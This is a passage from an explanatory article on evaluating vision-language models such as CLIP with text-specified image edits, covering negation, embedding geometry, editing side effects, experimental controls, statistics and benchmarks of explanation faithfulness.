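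The below-chance scores are partly due to how the questions were built, since two thirds of them had no correct option without a negation for a biased model to choose. But CLIP's embeddings of affirmative and negated captions also overlapped in a two-dimensional projection, which suggests that the model does have trouble with negation. One likely cause is a shortage of examples. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that negation occurs in at most 0.7% of training captions. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that data is probably not the whole problem, because models trained on extra negated captions still do worse when a question contains a negation.

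TheSentence "a gyoza without pleats" may move the embedding towards pleats rather than away from them. Image editors that use the same text encoder can make the same mistake. *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that image generators using CLIP's original text encoder often miss negation, and that replacing the encoder with one trained on negated captions helped.

In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found evidence that CLIP's embedding space already contains a direction for negation, and they used it to make CLIP respond better to "no" without retraining. They also argue that the usual retrieval scores can't show whether a model understood the negation. Their result is promising, but steering the encoder this way changes the model being tested, as correcting the gap does.

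It's simpler to avoid negation. A tester can name the opposite ("a smooth gyoza") or start from "a pleated gyoza" and move away from it. But some absences have no positive name. A tester might describe a street without pedestrians as "an empty street", but that would also remove the cars.

### How far a changed word moves the score

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) measured how CLIP-style models respond when the caption changes but the picture doesn't. Lee took 40,000 COCO photographs, each with five human-written captions, and made two kinds of new caption. Paraphrases kept the meaning, for instance by adding "In this image" or reordering the clauses. Altered captions replaced one word for an object, colour or number with another from the same list, so "dog" might become "cat".

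The similarity between picture $I$ and caption $c$ is $s(I, c)$. The invariance error is the average of $\lvert s(I,c) - s(I,c')\rvert$ over the paraphrases $c'$, and it should be low. For the altered captions, Lee subtracted the altered caption's score from the original caption's score, and the difference should be positive. The percentages in the table show how often the original caption scored higher, and guessing would give 50%.

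| Model | Error from paraphrasing | Gap, object changed | Gap, colour changed | Gap, number changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.037 (95.5%) | 0.015 (82.7%) | 0.004 (66.5%) |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.043 (95.6%) | 0.021 (86.9%) | 0.010 (76.5%) |
| SigLIP base | 0.055 | −0.017 (46.6%) | −0.017 (47.7%) | −0.016 (49.3%) |
| SigLIP 2 base | 0.041 | 0.011 (69.5%) | 0.006 (60.8%) | 0.006 (60.7%) |

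The first row is the most useful because ViT-B/16 is the version of CLIP that Yang and colleagues tested. Compared with a paraphrase, changing the object in the caption moved the score nearly five times as far, changing the colour about twice as far, and changing the number only half as far. This comparison slightly understates the effect of number words, because rises and falls cancel in the gap but not in the invariance error. Still, writing "three dumplings" instead of "two dumplings" seems to affect this encoder no more than rewording the sentence does, so explicit quantities in a CLIP prompt give the tester little control.

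The task was harder when Lee paraphrased a caption before altering it. ViT-B/16 then preferred the original in 74.7% of cases, down from 86.6%. The test's rules filtered out duplicates and very short captions but did not check that an altered caption was false. For example, a description of an overcast sky may still be acceptable after "white" is replaced with "grey".

The SigLIP results are hard to believe. SigLIP classifies pictures well, which it could hardly do if it scored a random wrong object above the right one more than half the time, and the large SigLIP 2 nearly matched the best answering model on Manea and colleagues' pairs. Lee suggests that the training method is responsible, because CLIP's training compares captions against each other while SigLIP's scores each picture-caption pair separately. An error in preparing the text for these models could produce the same pattern. Lee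 says each model received its official preprocessing, but the results need an independent check before anyone concludes that SigLIP ignores object names.

### Words for what was done to the picture

Some edits change a property of the image itself, such as its brightness, sharpness or rotation, rather than anything shown in it. Anis and colleagues tested whether CLIP and SigLIP understand descriptions of these changes. They applied 24 transformations to photographs from the Flickr8k collection and added a description of the change to each caption, such as "this image has decreased sharpness".

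The first test was whether models matched the longer caption more closely to the transformed picture than to the original. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but three CLIP models were right in 40.9–43.1% of cases and two SigLIP models in 45.8% and 47.2%. These below-chance scores suggest that transforming a picture usually lowered its similarity to any caption, and that the added words didn't make up for the loss.

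Anis and colleagues then kept the transformed picture and compared the two captions. CLIP scored the longer caption higher in 98.2–99.6% of cases, and the SigLIP models did so in 64.4% and 47.4%. CLIP's high rate may not reflect understanding. The differences in similarity were tiny, and judging from the first experiment, CLIP may simply give higher scores to captions that mention "this image", whatever the picture looks like. Comparing the same two captions with the untouched photograph would have tested this, but Anis and colleagues don't report that comparison.

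In the last experiment, the models had to choose the right description from 27. The best model was right 3.61% of the time, slightly less than the 3.7% expected from guessing. The right description was among a model's top five choices in at most 18.4% of cases, compared with 18.5% for guessing.

A CLIP direction from "a photo" to "a blurry photo" may therefore have little to do with how blurring a picture changes its embedding. Yang and colleagues' results for illumination loosely fit this. On photographs of food, the text endpoint had a discrepancy of 6.8%, compared with 7.4% for the straight-line blend of two pictures. On video frames of human actions, the figures were 7.3% and 7.9%. For textures, the text endpoint's discrepancy was zero, but that result is uninformative.

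Anis and colleagues also asked three older editing systems, including InstructPix2Pix, to rotate a picture by 90 degrees, and none of them did. A few examples from old editors don't show what current ones can do. This gap hardly matters for testing, because any image library can rotate, blur or brighten a photograph by an exact amount, and text has no advantage for changes like these.

### Everything that differs between two prompts

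The rotation can't separate the difference the tester cares about from the other differences between two prompts. If the source is "a photo of a gyoza" and the target is "a triangular gyoza on a wooden board in a restaurant", the plane mixes shape with the board and the restaurant. Yang and colleagues' rule of changing only the attribute word guards against this, though their printed gyoza prompts, "A photo of a gyoza" and "A photo of triangular gyoza.", also differ in an article.

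Yang and colleagues also checked whether wording matters when the meaning stays the same. Different templates and synonyms for an attribute produced embeddings very similar to that of the reference prompt. Changing the class name made a larger difference, especially when the alternative was a scientific name or an unusual alias, such as "man-eater" for the great white shark. They conclude that the transformations are not overly sensitive to wording. But they compared only the prompt embeddings, not the directions those prompts define or the extents at which labels flip, and a direction can change much more than a prompt does.

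Take two target prompts with synonyms for "triangular". Each has a similarity of 0.90 to the source prompt, and they have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. The cosine between the second axes they define is

$$\frac{0.95 - 0.90 \times 0.90}{1 - 0.90^2} = \frac{0.14}{0.19} \approx 0.74$$

The two prompts are only 18° apart, but the two directions of change are 42° apart. Even if the synonyms had a similarity of 0.98, the directions would differ by about 27°. The angle grows because subtraction removes what the prompts share, so a small difference in wording makes up a large part of the little that remains.

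A tester should run the edit with several paraphrases and report how much the value at which the label flips varies. If "triangular", "three-cornered" and "triangle-shaped" flip the label at 0.77, 0.74 and 0.80, the result doesn't depend on one phrase. If one of them never flips it, a certificate based on a single phrase would have been misleading. Agreement doesn't prove that the direction is right, because all three phrases pass through the same encoder and probably pick up the same associations from it.

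### A score that falls whatever the attribute

In the gyoza example, the source prompt also serves as the prompt for the label "gyoza". Yang and colleagues do not discuss what follows from this, but it is a short step from their formulas. The label's prompt $u_c$ is then the first axis $e_1$, which is perpendicular both to the second axis and to the remainder $z_\perp$. Only one term of the score survives:

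$$\langle \gamma(\varphi), u_c\rangle = r\cos\varphi\,\langle e_1, e_1\rangle + r\sin\varphi\,\langle e_2, e_1\rangle + \langle z_\perp, e_1\rangle = r\cos\varphi$$

The cosine is highest at $\varphi = 0$, so the score for "gyoza" falls beyond that point, whether the target is "triangular", "soft" or a word with no visible meaning. (If the photograph starts at a negative angle, the score first rises to its peak.) The attribute affects how far the rotation goes and how the other labels' scores change, but it doesn't prevent the original label's score from falling.

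This handicap is easy to calculate for a photograph that starts at 0°, where the full edit adds $r(u_{a'} - u_a)$ to the embedding. Each label's score therefore changes by $r$ times the difference between its similarity to the target prompt and to the source prompt. The gyoza label is the same as the source prompt, so their similarity is exactly 1 and the label's score can only fall.

The next table uses invented similarities. The photograph again scores 0.31 for gyoza and 0.27 for samosa, and $r$ is 0.31 in every row. The gyoza and samosa prompts have a similarity of 0.80. In the last row, we assume the photograph's shadow starts along the "half-moon" prompt.

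| Source prompt | Target prompt | Target's similarity to gyoza, samosa | Change for gyoza | Change for samosa | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gyoza | triangular gyoza | 0.90, 0.85 | −0.031 | +0.016 | 0.279, 0.286 |
| gyoza | imported gyoza | 0.90, 0.77 | −0.031 | −0.009 | 0.279, 0.261 |
| half-moon gyoza (0.92, 0.76) | triangular gyoza | 0.90, 0.85 | −0.006 | +0.028 | 0.304, 0.298 |

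In the first row, the label flips to samosa, but two thirds of the change in the margin comes from the gyoza score's automatic fall. The word "imported" describes nothing visible, yet it lowers the gyoza score by just as much and cuts gyoza's lead from 0.040 to 0.018. The same drop would have flipped the label of a photograph that began with a lead of 0.02. In the third row, both prompts name a shape, so gyoza's disadvantage nearly disappears and the label no longer flips.

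Comparing two attribute prompts is therefore a better default than adding an attribute to a bare class name. But the tester has to know which attribute the photograph already shows, and there may be no good word for it. The two prompts also won't be equally close to the label. "Half-moon gyoza" is probably closer to "gyoza" than "triangular gyoza" is, since most gyoza are half-moons. This remaining difference comes from the encoder's association between shape and dish, which is at least close to what the tester wanted to measure.

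As a second control, the tester can repeat the edit with irrelevant words such as "imported" or "purchased", chosen so that their prompts are about as far from the source prompt as the real target is. If "triangular" flips the label for 40 of 100 photographs and the irrelevant words flip it for 35, shape explains little of the effect. Yang and colleagues' illustration includes a similar control by accident. When they moved the same gyoza towards "A photo of gyoza on a plate", the label stayed at gyoza throughout, so the handicap alone wasn't enough to flip it in that case. But they don't give the angle of that edit, and a short rotation would have been a weaker test.

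No word is entirely irrelevant to an encoder trained on web captions. "Imported", for example, may bring in packaging and supermarket shelves. It therefore makes sense to test a dozen words meant to be irrelevant and look at the whole range of results, in case the model associates one of them with something unexpected.

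## How can an editor's side effects be told from a model's failure?

Irrelevant words are a control for embedding shifts. Edited pictures need controls too, because an editor can follow a clear instruction and still change something else. It may alter a feature that usually appears with the one named in the instruction, damage the picture, or leave it subtly different from a camera photograph.

### Three ways an edit can mislead

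Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so most X-rays that show a drain also show a collapsed lung. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested whether classifiers rely on the drain instead of the lung. They trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays and used it to remove collapsed lungs from X-rays that showed both. With LANCE's method, which applies the prompt to the whole picture, the drain disappeared too. Side effects can imitate a model's failure, but this one would have hidden it, because a classifier that relied only on drains would still have correctly reported no collapsed lung.

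The same thing can happen in ordinary photographs. An editor that moves a dumpling to a beach at sunset will probably also turn the dumpling orange, because objects in sunset photographs usually look orange.

Editing artefacts can also make a model appear to fail. Pérez-García and colleagues also tested models that trace the outline of the lungs. They edited X-rays of healthy lungs to add fluid, then compared each traced outline with the correct one for the original X-ray. LANCE's method had moved the edges of the lungs, so the correct outline no longer fitted the edited image. A model trained on varied X-rays scored 95.5 on the originals (100 is a perfect overlap), 80.1 on LANCE's edits, and 93.9 when the same edit was made with RadEdit, the researchers' own method. Most of the apparent failure therefore came from LANCE's editing.

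Even an edit with no visible flaw can make a picture less like the photographs the model was trained on. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this in *ImageNet-E* by adding noise to the backgrounds of animal photographs and then removing it, without asking for any change. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.88 points, from 80.01%, while the conventionally trained classifiers lost between 0.7 and 2.1 points. Small artefacts may have caused some of the loss, and this test can't separate their effect from that of the shift.

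Li and colleagues call the loss from editing with no requested change negligible compared with the effects of their real edits. That is fair for most of the classifiers but understates the loss for CLIP. CLIP lost 15.28 points when the background was made more complex, only about three times what it lost when no change was requested. When the animal was enlarged to fill the frame, CLIP lost 3.33 points, less than with no requested change, although the enlargement used fewer denoising steps.

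They also used the Fréchet inception distance to check that the edited collection resembled ImageNet as a whole. This measure compares the image features of two collections and is lower when they are more similar. Their pictures with random backgrounds scored 15.57, while an older collection with pasted backgrounds scored 34.99. But a collection can be close to the originals on average and still contain changes that CLIP responds to.

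### What the correct edit would be

Calling a change a side effect assumes that we know what the edited picture should look like. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that a collection of labelled pictures is almost never enough to determine this, however large it is.

In their example, 20% of the young people and 40% of the old people in a collection have grey hair. An editor has to make a young man without grey hair look old. If ageing affects hair, the chance that his hair should turn grey might be 40%. If age and grey hair only share a cause, and ageing itself has no effect on hair, the chance is zero. Both explanations produce the same collection of pictures, so an editor trained on it can't learn from it which one is correct.

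A person can add the missing knowledge as a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. Here an arrow runs from age to grey hair, but none runs from age to gender. Pan and Bareinboim prove that the diagram still doesn't determine the whole edited picture. They construct two explanations that fit both the pictures and the diagram. Under one, the young man has a 40% chance of turning grey, and under the other, 25%.

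The diagram does allow an answer to a more modest question. The user chooses a "care set", the labelled features that the edit has to get right, and accepts a range of probabilities for each outcome. Since age has no effect on gender, the man must remain a man. His chance of turning grey must lie between 25% and 50%, and simple counting shows why:

- Of 100 young men, 20 have grey hair and 80 don't. Once they are old, 40 will have it.
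- If the 20 stay grey, another 20 of the 80 must turn grey, which is 25%.
- If the 20 all lose their grey hair, 40 of the 80 must turn grey, which is 50%.

If we also assume that ageing never turns grey hair dark again, only 25% is left. These assumptions come from knowledge about people rather than from the pictures. Features without labels stay undetermined. In another of Pan and Bareinboim's examples, the labels and diagram don't establish whether a person should still be smiling after the edit.

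Ordinary editors can change too much or too little. If a collection has mostly older men and younger women, an editor that ages a woman's face may also turn her into a man. An editor that changes only her wrinkles changes too little, because it doesn't turn her hair grey.

Pan and Bareinboim measured both mistakes on pictures of coloured digits, some with a blue bar across the top. They designed the pictures so that higher digits made the bar less likely to appear, while digit and colour were correlated but didn't affect each other. When an editor changes a red "3" with a bar into a "6", the digit should therefore stay red, and the bar should disappear at least 66% of the time. One existing method often changed the colour. Another changed only the digit, leaving the bar in place when it should usually have disappeared. Pan and Bareinboim's own method, which uses the diagram, stayed within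 the permitted range.

A tester doesn't always want the realistic version, however. To find out whether an age classifier uses wrinkles or hair colour, the tester should change the wrinkles and keep the hair the same, even though real ageing would often change both. To find out how the classifier will treat the same people in 30 years, the tester should let the hair change too.

Penzel and Denzler compare having a person inspect edited pictures to choosing a care set, because that person decides which features matter. An instruction can also list the features to keep. But *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) notes that text control is often too imprecise for counterfactual reasoning in real-world scenes.

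### Whether the shadow should change too

If an editor makes a dumpling triangular, it should also update the dumpling's shadow and its reflection in any mirror behind it, because both depend on the dumpling's shape. It shouldn't add a bowl of chutney, which may often appear beside triangular pastries but doesn't result from the change in shape.

It is harder to decide whether a change in lighting counts as a side effect. A real sunset would tint the dumpling, so a realistic change of background also changes the object's colour. The tester can accept this and report the combined effect of background and light. To separate the two, the tester needs another edit that casts the same orange light on the dumpling in its original setting. The tester can also test the shadow separately by putting a triangular one beneath the half-moon dumpling. If the model's label stays the same, the new shadow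 wasn't enough by itself to change it.

RadEdit's method suits such cases because it divides the picture into three kinds of region. The prompt acts only inside an "edit" mask, here the collapsed lung. At every denoising step, the program restores everything inside a "keep" mask, here the drain. The rest of the picture can adjust without following the prompt, which prevents a visible border around the edit. For a dumpling, the keep mask could cover the chopsticks and most of the plate, so that the shadow could still change.

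The masks can't separate features that occupy the same pixels. If the editor is told to make gyoza triangular and also makes them browner, because fried samosas are brown, no mask can keep the old colour while allowing the new shape. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes correlated features mostly don't overlap.

### Controls and what they rule out

The simplest control is a null edit, which runs the photograph through the same editor with the same settings but requests no change. If the model's label still changes, the attribute being tested can't be the cause. LANCE's null edit lowered CLIP's score by 0.4 points and ImageNet-E's lowered it by 4.88, so a tester can't use one editor's figure for another. A null edit may do less damage than a real one because it requires no new content.

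A placebo edit changes an attribute that shouldn't matter, as when Penzel and Denzler darkened the background behind the dog. It should alter about as much of the picture as the target edit, preferably on the same object. For the triangular gyoza, the tester might rearrange the pleats along the dumpling's edge. If the triangular edit flips many labels and the pleat edit flips hardly any, general damage from repainting the dumpling probably didn't cause the flips. The cause could still be something else that the editor changes only when it makes the dumpling triangular.

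To reverse the edit, the editor is asked to turn the triangular gyoza back into a half-moon. The result should have the original shape, but it has been through the editor twice. If the model's label returns to gyoza, any damage that survived both passes wasn't enough to keep the label at samosa. If the label stays at samosa, either the damage matters or the editor failed to restore the shape. This control is poor at detecting correlated changes because they often reverse along with the attribute. For example, if the dumpling turned brown when it became triangular, it may turn pale again when its shape is restored.

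A second editor helps to rule out the quirks of the first, as the lung outlines showed. Ding and colleagues ran EDCT-Bench with two editors. Agreement between editors is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are often trained on similar pictures and may share the same correlations. LANCE and RadEdit used the same diffusion model in the X-ray tests, but the lung outlines still revealed a difference between them because the fault lay in LANCE's procedure rather than in that model.

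Pérez-García and colleagues also used a second classifier that they had more reason to trust. In a test on COVID-19 X-rays, the suspect classifier had learned from positive X-rays that all came from one source and negative ones that all came from another, so it could learn to recognise the source. The trusted classifier had learned from positive and negative X-rays from the same source. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test X-rays and on ones from which RadEdit had removed the disease.

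| Condition | Classifier | Ordinary pictures | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | suspect | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | trusted | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung | suspect | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung | trusted | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The trusted classifiers mostly stopped detecting the disease after editing, which suggests that the editor had removed it and that the suspect classifiers' errors are genuine. But the two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the edited sets contain only disease-free pictures, and a classifier that always answered "healthy" would score 100% on them. The trusted classifiers may also be less sensitive to artefacts. The 12-point drop for collapsed lungs could come from some remaining reliance on drains, as the researchers think, or from flaws in the edited pictures.

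Photographing the real change is the only one of these controls that doesn't use an editor. Penzel and Denzler did this for orientation with a turntable, and a tester could fold some gyoza into triangles. The camera, light and plate should stay the same, or the photographs will differ in other ways too. According to Li and colleagues, this is a problem with ObjectNet, a collection of household objects that people photographed in unusual poses at home. Its pictures differ from ImageNet's in more than the pose, so it's hard to tell which difference lowers a model's accuracy. In medicine, suitable images may be rare. Pérez-García and colleagues had only 16 real test X-rays with a drain and no collapsed lung, compared with more than 600 edited ones.

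### Regenerating the ordinary pictures

Testers often compare edited pictures with untouched photographs, so only one group has been through an image model. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their study of training priors. When their ordinary pictures came from existing collections, they had Gemini redraw each one with the same object, background, lighting and camera angle. For animal colours and traffic signs, they generated the ordinary pictures from scratch. Gemini also made the altered versions, such as a three-legged peacock. They then put both groups through the same human checks and reduced every picture to 512 pixels on a side.

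A model that simply does badly on Gemini's pictures should therefore do badly on both groups. But for colours, sign shapes and positions, Gemini made the ordinary picture first and then edited it, so the altered version went through Gemini one more time. A stricter control would also put the ordinary picture through Gemini again, for example with an instruction to recolour an orange tiger orange.

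The two human annotators also rejected very different shares of each type of edit. They rejected pictures that had visible editing boundaries, broken textures or ambiguous answers, or that didn't show the intended label. They accepted about 90% of the colour and sign-shape edits, but only 36.4% of the leg-count edits and 38.5% of the position edits. The accepted pictures should have few obvious artefacts, but for legs and positions they are a much narrower selection of what the editor produced.

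Some differences between the groups don't come from Gemini. In the direction test, the ordinary objects faced front, back, left or right, and all the altered ones faced up or down. Wang and colleagues point out that accuracy could therefore differ because up and down are rare directions in general, rather than because of what the model has learned about a particular object.

They also have evidence that doesn't depend on matching the two groups. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised the largest model's accuracy by 27.2 points on altered pictures but only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The test pictures hadn't changed, so where the examples corrected an answer, artefacts can't have made the picture unreadable. The examples may still have helped the model to cope with odd-looking pictures.

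### When 18% flip and 11% would have flipped anyway

Suppose a tester has 100 photographs that CLIP labels "gyoza". An edit that makes the dumplings triangular flips 18 labels, and a null edit of the same photographs flips 11. The difference of 7 is not necessarily the number of flips caused by shape, because the same totals can come from very different results for the individual photographs.

| Flipped after both edits | Only after the target edit | Only after the null edit | After neither | p-value |
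|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7 | 0 | 82 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 13 | 6 | 76 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 18 | 11 | 71 | 0.26 |

In every row, 7 more photographs flipped only after the target edit than only after the null edit. The number that flipped only after the target edit can be anything from 7 to 18, and the tester can't find it without keeping the results for each photograph.

The p-values come from the exact form of McNemar's test, which uses only the photographs that flipped after one edit and not the other. If the two edits were equally disruptive, each of these photographs would be equally likely to have flipped after either one. A split of 7 to 0 would then be surprising, but a split of 18 to 11 would not. So flip rates of 18% and 11% may be fairly good evidence that the target edit does more than the null edit, or hardly any evidence, depending on how many photographs flipped after both edits.

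Even the first row doesn't show that shape alone flipped seven labels. A label flips when its lead over the next label falls to zero, and the editor and the new shape may both reduce that lead. Suppose passing through the editor reduces the lead of "gyoza" by 0.015 and the triangular shape reduces it by 0.03. If a photograph starts with a lead of 0.04, neither change alone flips the label, but together they do, and subtraction attributes the whole flip to shape. If another photograph starts with a lead of 0.01, either change alone would be enough, so both edits flip the label and subtraction attributes none of the flip to shape. As long as both changes can only reduce the lead, shape alone could flip anywhere from 0 to 18 labels.

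When the model provides scores, subtracting them is safer than subtracting flips. In both photographs, the lead falls by 0.045 after the target edit and by 0.015 after the null edit. The difference of 0.03 is the effect of shape if the effects are additive and the editor does the same incidental damage in both edits. Since a null edit may do less damage than the target edit, the tester should repeat the calculation with a placebo edit.

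Repeating the null edit with different random noise shows how stable the 11 flips are. If a second run also flips 11 labels but only two photographs flip both times, a single run is weak evidence about any particular photograph. The tester then needs to run each edit several times and compare how often each photograph flips. General damage is a less likely explanation for the target flips if most of them go to "samosa" while the null flips scatter across "ravioli", "dumplings" and "pierogi". However, the editor may still have added something else that looks like a samosa.

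## What have text-specified edits shown about current models?

Across studies from 2025 and 2026, models that answer in words often kept their old answer after an edit that should have changed it. The share of cases where this happened ranged from about 3% to more than 75%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers edited, and some from the age of the models.

### Editing the evidence that a model cites

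A VLM's explanation of its answer can sound reasonable without describing what led to the answer. In EDCT-Bench, Ding and colleagues test each explanation by editing whatever it mentions in the image.

The tested model answers a question about a picture and then, in the same conversation, gives its reasons. A language model picks out up to two visual details that the explanation cites and writes an instruction to change each one. An image editor makes the changes, the second on top of the first. After each edit that passes the check of changed pixels, the tested model answers the original question again and gives a new explanation. A language model then awards two marks, each 0 or 1: one for whether the answer fits the edited picture, and one for whether the explanation relies only on things that the picture still shows. The score is the product of the two, so an edit counts as a success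 only if both marks are 1.

In one example, the model recognised a racket by its stringed surface. The editor replaced the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's, but the model gave the same answer and still mentioned strings.

A model is sometimes right to keep the same answer after an edit. For example, it might cite headlights, tyres and a windscreen as evidence that an image shows a car. If an edit removes the headlights, the image still shows a car, so the model should repeat its answer but stop citing the headlights.

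Ding and colleagues chose 300 image-question pairs: 160 about everyday scenes, 80 about driving and 60 about 3D orientation and position. They preferred questions whose answers were sensitive to edits, so the scores aren't estimates of how often explanations fail in ordinary use.

| Model | Answer fits, first edit | Explanation fits, first edit | Both fit, all edits (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
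| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 (0.55–0.65) |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 (0.51–0.62) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 (0.42–0.53) |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 (0.41–0.53) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 (0.38–0.49) |

Every model updated its answers more reliably than its explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.71 for answers and 0.61 for explanations, so in at least a tenth of the first edits, its answer fitted the new picture while its explanation relied on something the edit had removed or altered.

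All six models did worst on the three-dimensional questions, with scores from 0.22 for Gemma to 0.43 for Gemini. The image editor may have caused some of these failures, because turning an object around is a hard edit and the pixel check can pass a failed edit, as it did with the rugby ball.

### Swapping the editor and the judge

Ding and colleagues repeated the test of Gemini 2.5 Flash with two image editors and two language models. With Qwen3-235B as the language model, the score was 0.61 when Gemini 3 Pro Image made the edits and 0.60 when FLUX.2 Max did. With GPT-5.2, the scores were 0.53 and 0.54.

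The choice of editor hardly mattered, and the choice of language model seemed to matter more. The difference between language models appeared with both editors, but its size is in some doubt because the 95% intervals overlap (0.56–0.67 and 0.47–0.59 for the edits by Gemini 3 Pro Image). Its cause is unclear because the same language model chose the details, wrote the instructions and judged the replies. GPT-5.2 may have judged more strictly or written harder edits. Having both language models judge the same saved replies would separate these explanations.

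A drop from 0.61 to 0.53 is half the gap between the best and worst models in the table, so scores can be compared only if the language model was the same. Even then, small differences between models mean little. Over five runs with identical settings, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.578 with a standard deviation of 0.036, which is larger than its lead over GLM-4.6V.

In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) report a similar result from an earlier version of the test, which used 120 everyday questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 and 0.66 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and 0.56 and 0.58 with Qwen3-235B. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been lenient towards a model from its own family. But Qwen3-235B, though stricter than Gemini 2.5 Pro here, was more lenient than GPT-5.2 in the other study, so neither study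 establishes the true score.

The 2025 version also used a stricter definition of faithfulness, under which altering a cited detail had to change the output in a predictable way. The 2026 definition allows for the possibility that other details support the same answer. Because the two versions use different questions and definitions, comparing their scores can't show whether models have improved.

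Human judgements support the 2026 scoring. Two people agreed on 88 of 100 edits, and the automatic score matched their verdict on 83 of those 88. This agreement is more informative than the similar rates for checking edits, because a judge that always gave the same verdict would probably have been right only about half the time here.

### Why a pass doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful

Suppose a model recognises cars by their outline but, when asked why, lists whatever car parts it finds in the picture. It first cites headlights, tyres and a windscreen. After the editor removes the headlights, the model still answers "car" and cites the tyres and windscreen. It passes the test, although none of those parts led to either answer. Ding and colleagues accept this limit and say a pass means only that the tested edits revealed no inconsistency.

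An edit that should change the answer, and does, is better evidence. If an edit turns a red traffic light green and the model's advice changes from "stop" to "go", the advice depends on the light, or on something else the editor changed with it. But the model's explanation may still be incomplete, because the model may also have used the brake lights of the car ahead without mentioning them. With at most two edits per picture, that possibility can easily go untested.

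Failures are also ambiguous. The model that kept citing strings may have used them to recognise the racket in the first picture, then misread the second. Its first explanation would then be faithful, and the failure would be a perception error.

Sometimes the answer options cause the problem, because removing an object may leave none of them correct. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), one edit removed a stroller from a picture with the question "What is the woman pushing?", and the main analysis kept the original four options. The paper therefore includes a separate control with the option "none". In that control, Qwen3.5-9B switched from "stroller" to "none" on this picture.

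### The smallest edit that changes the right answer

In *VisualFLIP*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used only edits that change the correct answer, so a model should never give the same answer to both images. They made each edit as small as they could. An edit might change a weight from 8 kg to 4 kg, or turn a mirror so that a laser beam ends somewhere else.

Only 172 of the 687 pairs are text-guided edits, made by instructing an image generator to alter existing pictures from MathVision, a collection of mathematics problems. A program drew the other 515 from templates, which gives exact control but shows less about how models handle edited photographs.

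The main measure is the collapse rate, which is the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer for both pictures, counting only pairs where it gets at least one right. Suppose a model gets both pictures right in 50 of 100 pairs and exactly one right in another 20. If it repeats its answer in 14 of those 20, its collapse rate is 14/70, or 20%. The remaining 30 pairs, where both answers are wrong, don't count because the model may have been unable to solve the problem.

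Zhu and colleagues tested 24 models, presenting the two pictures separately. The table lists the collapse rate for eight of them and the share of pairs where both answers were right.

| Model | Count changed | Attribute changed | Position changed | Rule changed | All pairs | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.1% | 61.7% | 34.7% | 34.9% | 50.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 47.2% | 60.1% | 39.7% | 24.2% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
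| Grok 4.3 | 22.9% | 12.0% | 28.8% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.0% | 8.3% | 20.3% | 12.2% | 13.1% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.1% | 4.5% | 11.4% | 9.5% | 7.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.3% | 3.4% | 12.8% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7% | 5.7% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 78.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.9% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 41.6% |

Zhu and colleagues name attributes and positions as the recurring weak points. That is true when the results for all models are combined, but the pattern seems to have changed. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-235B repeated their earlier answers most often after attribute edits, such as a new colour or printed value. Of the ten closed models from 2026, nine did so least often after attribute edits, and nine did so most often after position changes.

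A model can have a low collapse rate and still be inaccurate. Kimi K2.6 rarely repeated an answer but got both pictures right in only 41.6% of pairs. A model can also change its answers for no good reason, so Zhu and colleagues ran a placebo test on five models, using same-sized edits to parts of the picture that didn't matter. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the relevant edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones. GPT-5-mini did so after 81% and 40%, so a changed answer from that model is weak evidence that it used the edited detail.

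In a further test on some of the templates, models collapsed less often when the researchers changed more of the relevant elements. The overall rates are probably higher than for a random set of small edits, because the researchers dropped pairs with "ceiling behavior", presumably those that nearly every model solved.

Showing both pictures in one conversation can make the problem worse. Qwen3.6-Plus had a collapse rate of 6.8% in separate conversations, but it repeated its original answer in 39.2% of cases when it had already answered about the original picture in the same conversation. The corresponding figures rose slightly for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 10.1% to 11.4%, and fell for GPT-4o, from 50.6% to 13.2%. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the single-conversation measure counts only cases where the model keeps its first answer. Still, a tester who wants to isolate the effect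 of the edit should start a new conversation for each picture.

### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

A model can also answer with what is usually true of a familiar object instead of what the picture shows. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash draw well-known animals from the side and then add one leg to each. They discarded poor results by hand and kept 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, each at three resolutions.

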